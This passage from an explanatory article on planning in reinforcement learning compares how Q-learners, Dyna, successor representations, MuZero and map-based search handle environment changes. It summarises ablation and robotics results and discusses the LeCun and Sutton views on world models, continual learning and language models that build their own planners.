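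### Which changes each design can handle

In the table, the robot learns about a change away from the junction and has to choose before it can rehearse or retrain. Russek and colleagues tested some of these cases in simulation, and the other entries follow from how the designs work.

| Design | Changed reward | Changed route | Goal it never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | no | no | no |
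| Dyna | not until it rehearses | not until it rehearses | not until it rehearses |
| Successor representation | yes, in places its policy visits | no | partly, by reusing an old policy |
| MuZero | not until it retrains | not until it retrains | not until it retrains |
| Search with a separate map and list of values | yes | yes | yes, if the map and list cover it |
| The same, with cached values and arbitration | only if search is in control | only if search is in control | usually, since it has no reliable cached value for the goal |

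### What search contributes in practice

Researchers can measure what planning adds by removing it from a working system. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this with MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban and a small version of Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

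| Where the system used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere, only looking one step ahead in training | 46.7% |
| only to work out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| for both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| for both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Searching just two steps ahead was often enough, even for reasonable performance at Go. In the final test, search made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, where the system must swing a jointed arm upright.

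These tests resemble the two-room maze before the food spoiled. If nothing has changed since training, a good policy already contains most of what a search would find. So Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested it on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly, and searching too much lowered them. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the system still scored well below what it would have achieved by training on the new mazes.

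The search performed poorly in new mazes because it relied on a learned policy and learned values that were unreliable there. In Sokoban, a search that tried every action did much worse than the policy alone, even when the search had a perfect simulator. The system estimated values poorly for actions its policy rarely took, and trying every action exposed the search to those errors.

Search plays a larger role in recent robotics results, but those results also depend heavily on the model. *Second Thoughts* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.53 on three precise manipulation tasks when the planner was used 97% of the time, and 0.16 when it was used 47% of the time. The planner's actions probably also gave the system better experience to learn from, so this difference doesn't measure only the benefit of searching when choosing an action.

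In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), an upper-level planner sets subgoals for a lower-level one in long robot tasks. The system succeeded 38.6% of the time when it passed on a learned guess at the next subgoal without any search, but only 27.4% of the time when it searched with a more conventional upper-level model. That model predicted the results of actions but not whether the lower level would reach a subgoal, so the search could choose subgoals that looked reachable but weren't.

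Learning to predict can help a robot's policy as well. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that removing world-model training from its system lowered the success rate from 97.40% to 96.05% on a standard set of tasks, and from 72.70% to 65.49% on a harder set. The larger drop on the harder tasks fits the idea that a world model matters most when a policy can't rely on familiar situations.

### Training search results back into a fast policy

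Search improves MuZero's training because the network learns to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives each turn at the junction a probability of 0.5, and a search of 100 simulations goes left 85 times. Training then moves the network's probability for left towards 0.85. The next search starts from this better guess, explores the left corridor more thoroughly, and gives the network a better target. After enough rounds, the network turns left almost every time, even without search. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same search procedure generates the training examples and chooses moves in real games.

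A search tree can also give a better estimate of how good each step is than single attempts can. *Rollback* (2026) trains a robot to pull out blocks by trying many continuations of each step in a world model. It rates each step by the average result of all its continuations, so one lucky attempt can't make a poor step look good. Rating steps by the result of each single attempt instead lowered the success rate to 59.33%, the lowest of the versions compared.

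Like the reactive policy that Labiosa and Hanna trained to copy a planner, the trained network ends up with something close to a habit. The habit can mislead later searches. Suppose the maze robot has a separate list of food values, and its network gives turning left a probability of 0.99. After the news that the food on the left is worthless, every simulation of the left corridor correctly predicts a return of 0. But with $c$ at 1 and untried actions starting at 0, the selection rule sends about 98 simulations left before it tries the right. A robot that has time for only 50 simulations will never simulate the right corridor, and will turn left even though all its simulations predicted a return of 0 there.

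*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) addresses the problem of planning in a changed environment with a network trained in the old one. Designers can reduce this problem by making the search explore more widely, but this requires more simulations.

### LeCun, Sutton and training at scale

Researchers disagree about whether designers should build these parts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that they should. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine that learns an explicit world model largely by observation and plans by looking for actions with the lowest predicted cost. The machine could then train a fast policy to imitate the planner. This design is attractive because one world model can serve many goals, including goals nobody thought of during training.

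LeCun co-wrote *LeWorldModel* (2026), which compares a planner of this kind with policies that learn from recorded behaviour. Long tasks are still hard for such planners. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta, succeeds in only 11.6% of the long robot tasks in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*. The much higher scores of *PLaW-VLA* suggest that a trained policy can be the better choice for familiar tasks, although the two systems were trained differently and the higher scores include shorter tasks. *LeWAM* (2026) avoids the choice with a single model that can act directly or use its own predictions to compare possible actions.

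Sutton also wants agents to have world models and to plan, as Dyna does. He disagrees with LeCun mainly about how agents should learn. Sutton gives reward a central place and wants learning to continue for as long as the agent acts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that agents will have to learn mainly from their own experience to go beyond what people already know.

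One difficulty with this approach is that networks forget. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes agents that learned six tasks in sequence. They learned each new task quickly because they could keep their knowledge of the world and plan with a different reward function. But agents that simply kept training stopped performing well on an old task as soon as they switched to a new one. Replaying stored experiences helped, but less and less as the old ones became a smaller share of the total. *SE-JEPA* (2026) combines LeCun's kind of model with continual learning. It keeps several predictors from earlier experience and reuses the one that seems to suit the current situation, judging by its recent errors. It succeeded more often than an earlier adaptive system when objects had unfamiliar shapes or colours.

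Others expect large networks to develop the missing parts by themselves, as the Sokoban network developed its route planner. Zhu explains how language models could do this. To predict the text of a story, a model may have to predict what a character does next, predict what happens as a result, or infer what someone must have done to cause an event. So the same training objective can teach a policy, a model of consequences, and a way to reason back from results to actions. Training on outcomes can then strengthen whichever of these abilities lead to success.

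The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view, since GPT-6 Astra did very well without the outside modelling system that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much. However, when GPT-6 Astra could run code, it sometimes wrote a planning program. Training at scale may therefore produce systems that build explicit planners when they need them. If so, such planners would be useful, as LeCun argues, but people would not have to design them, as he thinks they must.

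An explicit world model can still save a language model many actions. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used outside software tools 29.78 times per task on average, while agents that combined the same language model with an explicit world model used them between 1.12 and 7.91 times. Fewer calls don't necessarily mean better results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, but the difference matters wherever each action is slow, expensive or hard to undo. Robots face those conditions more often than game-playing programs do, and they have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text.
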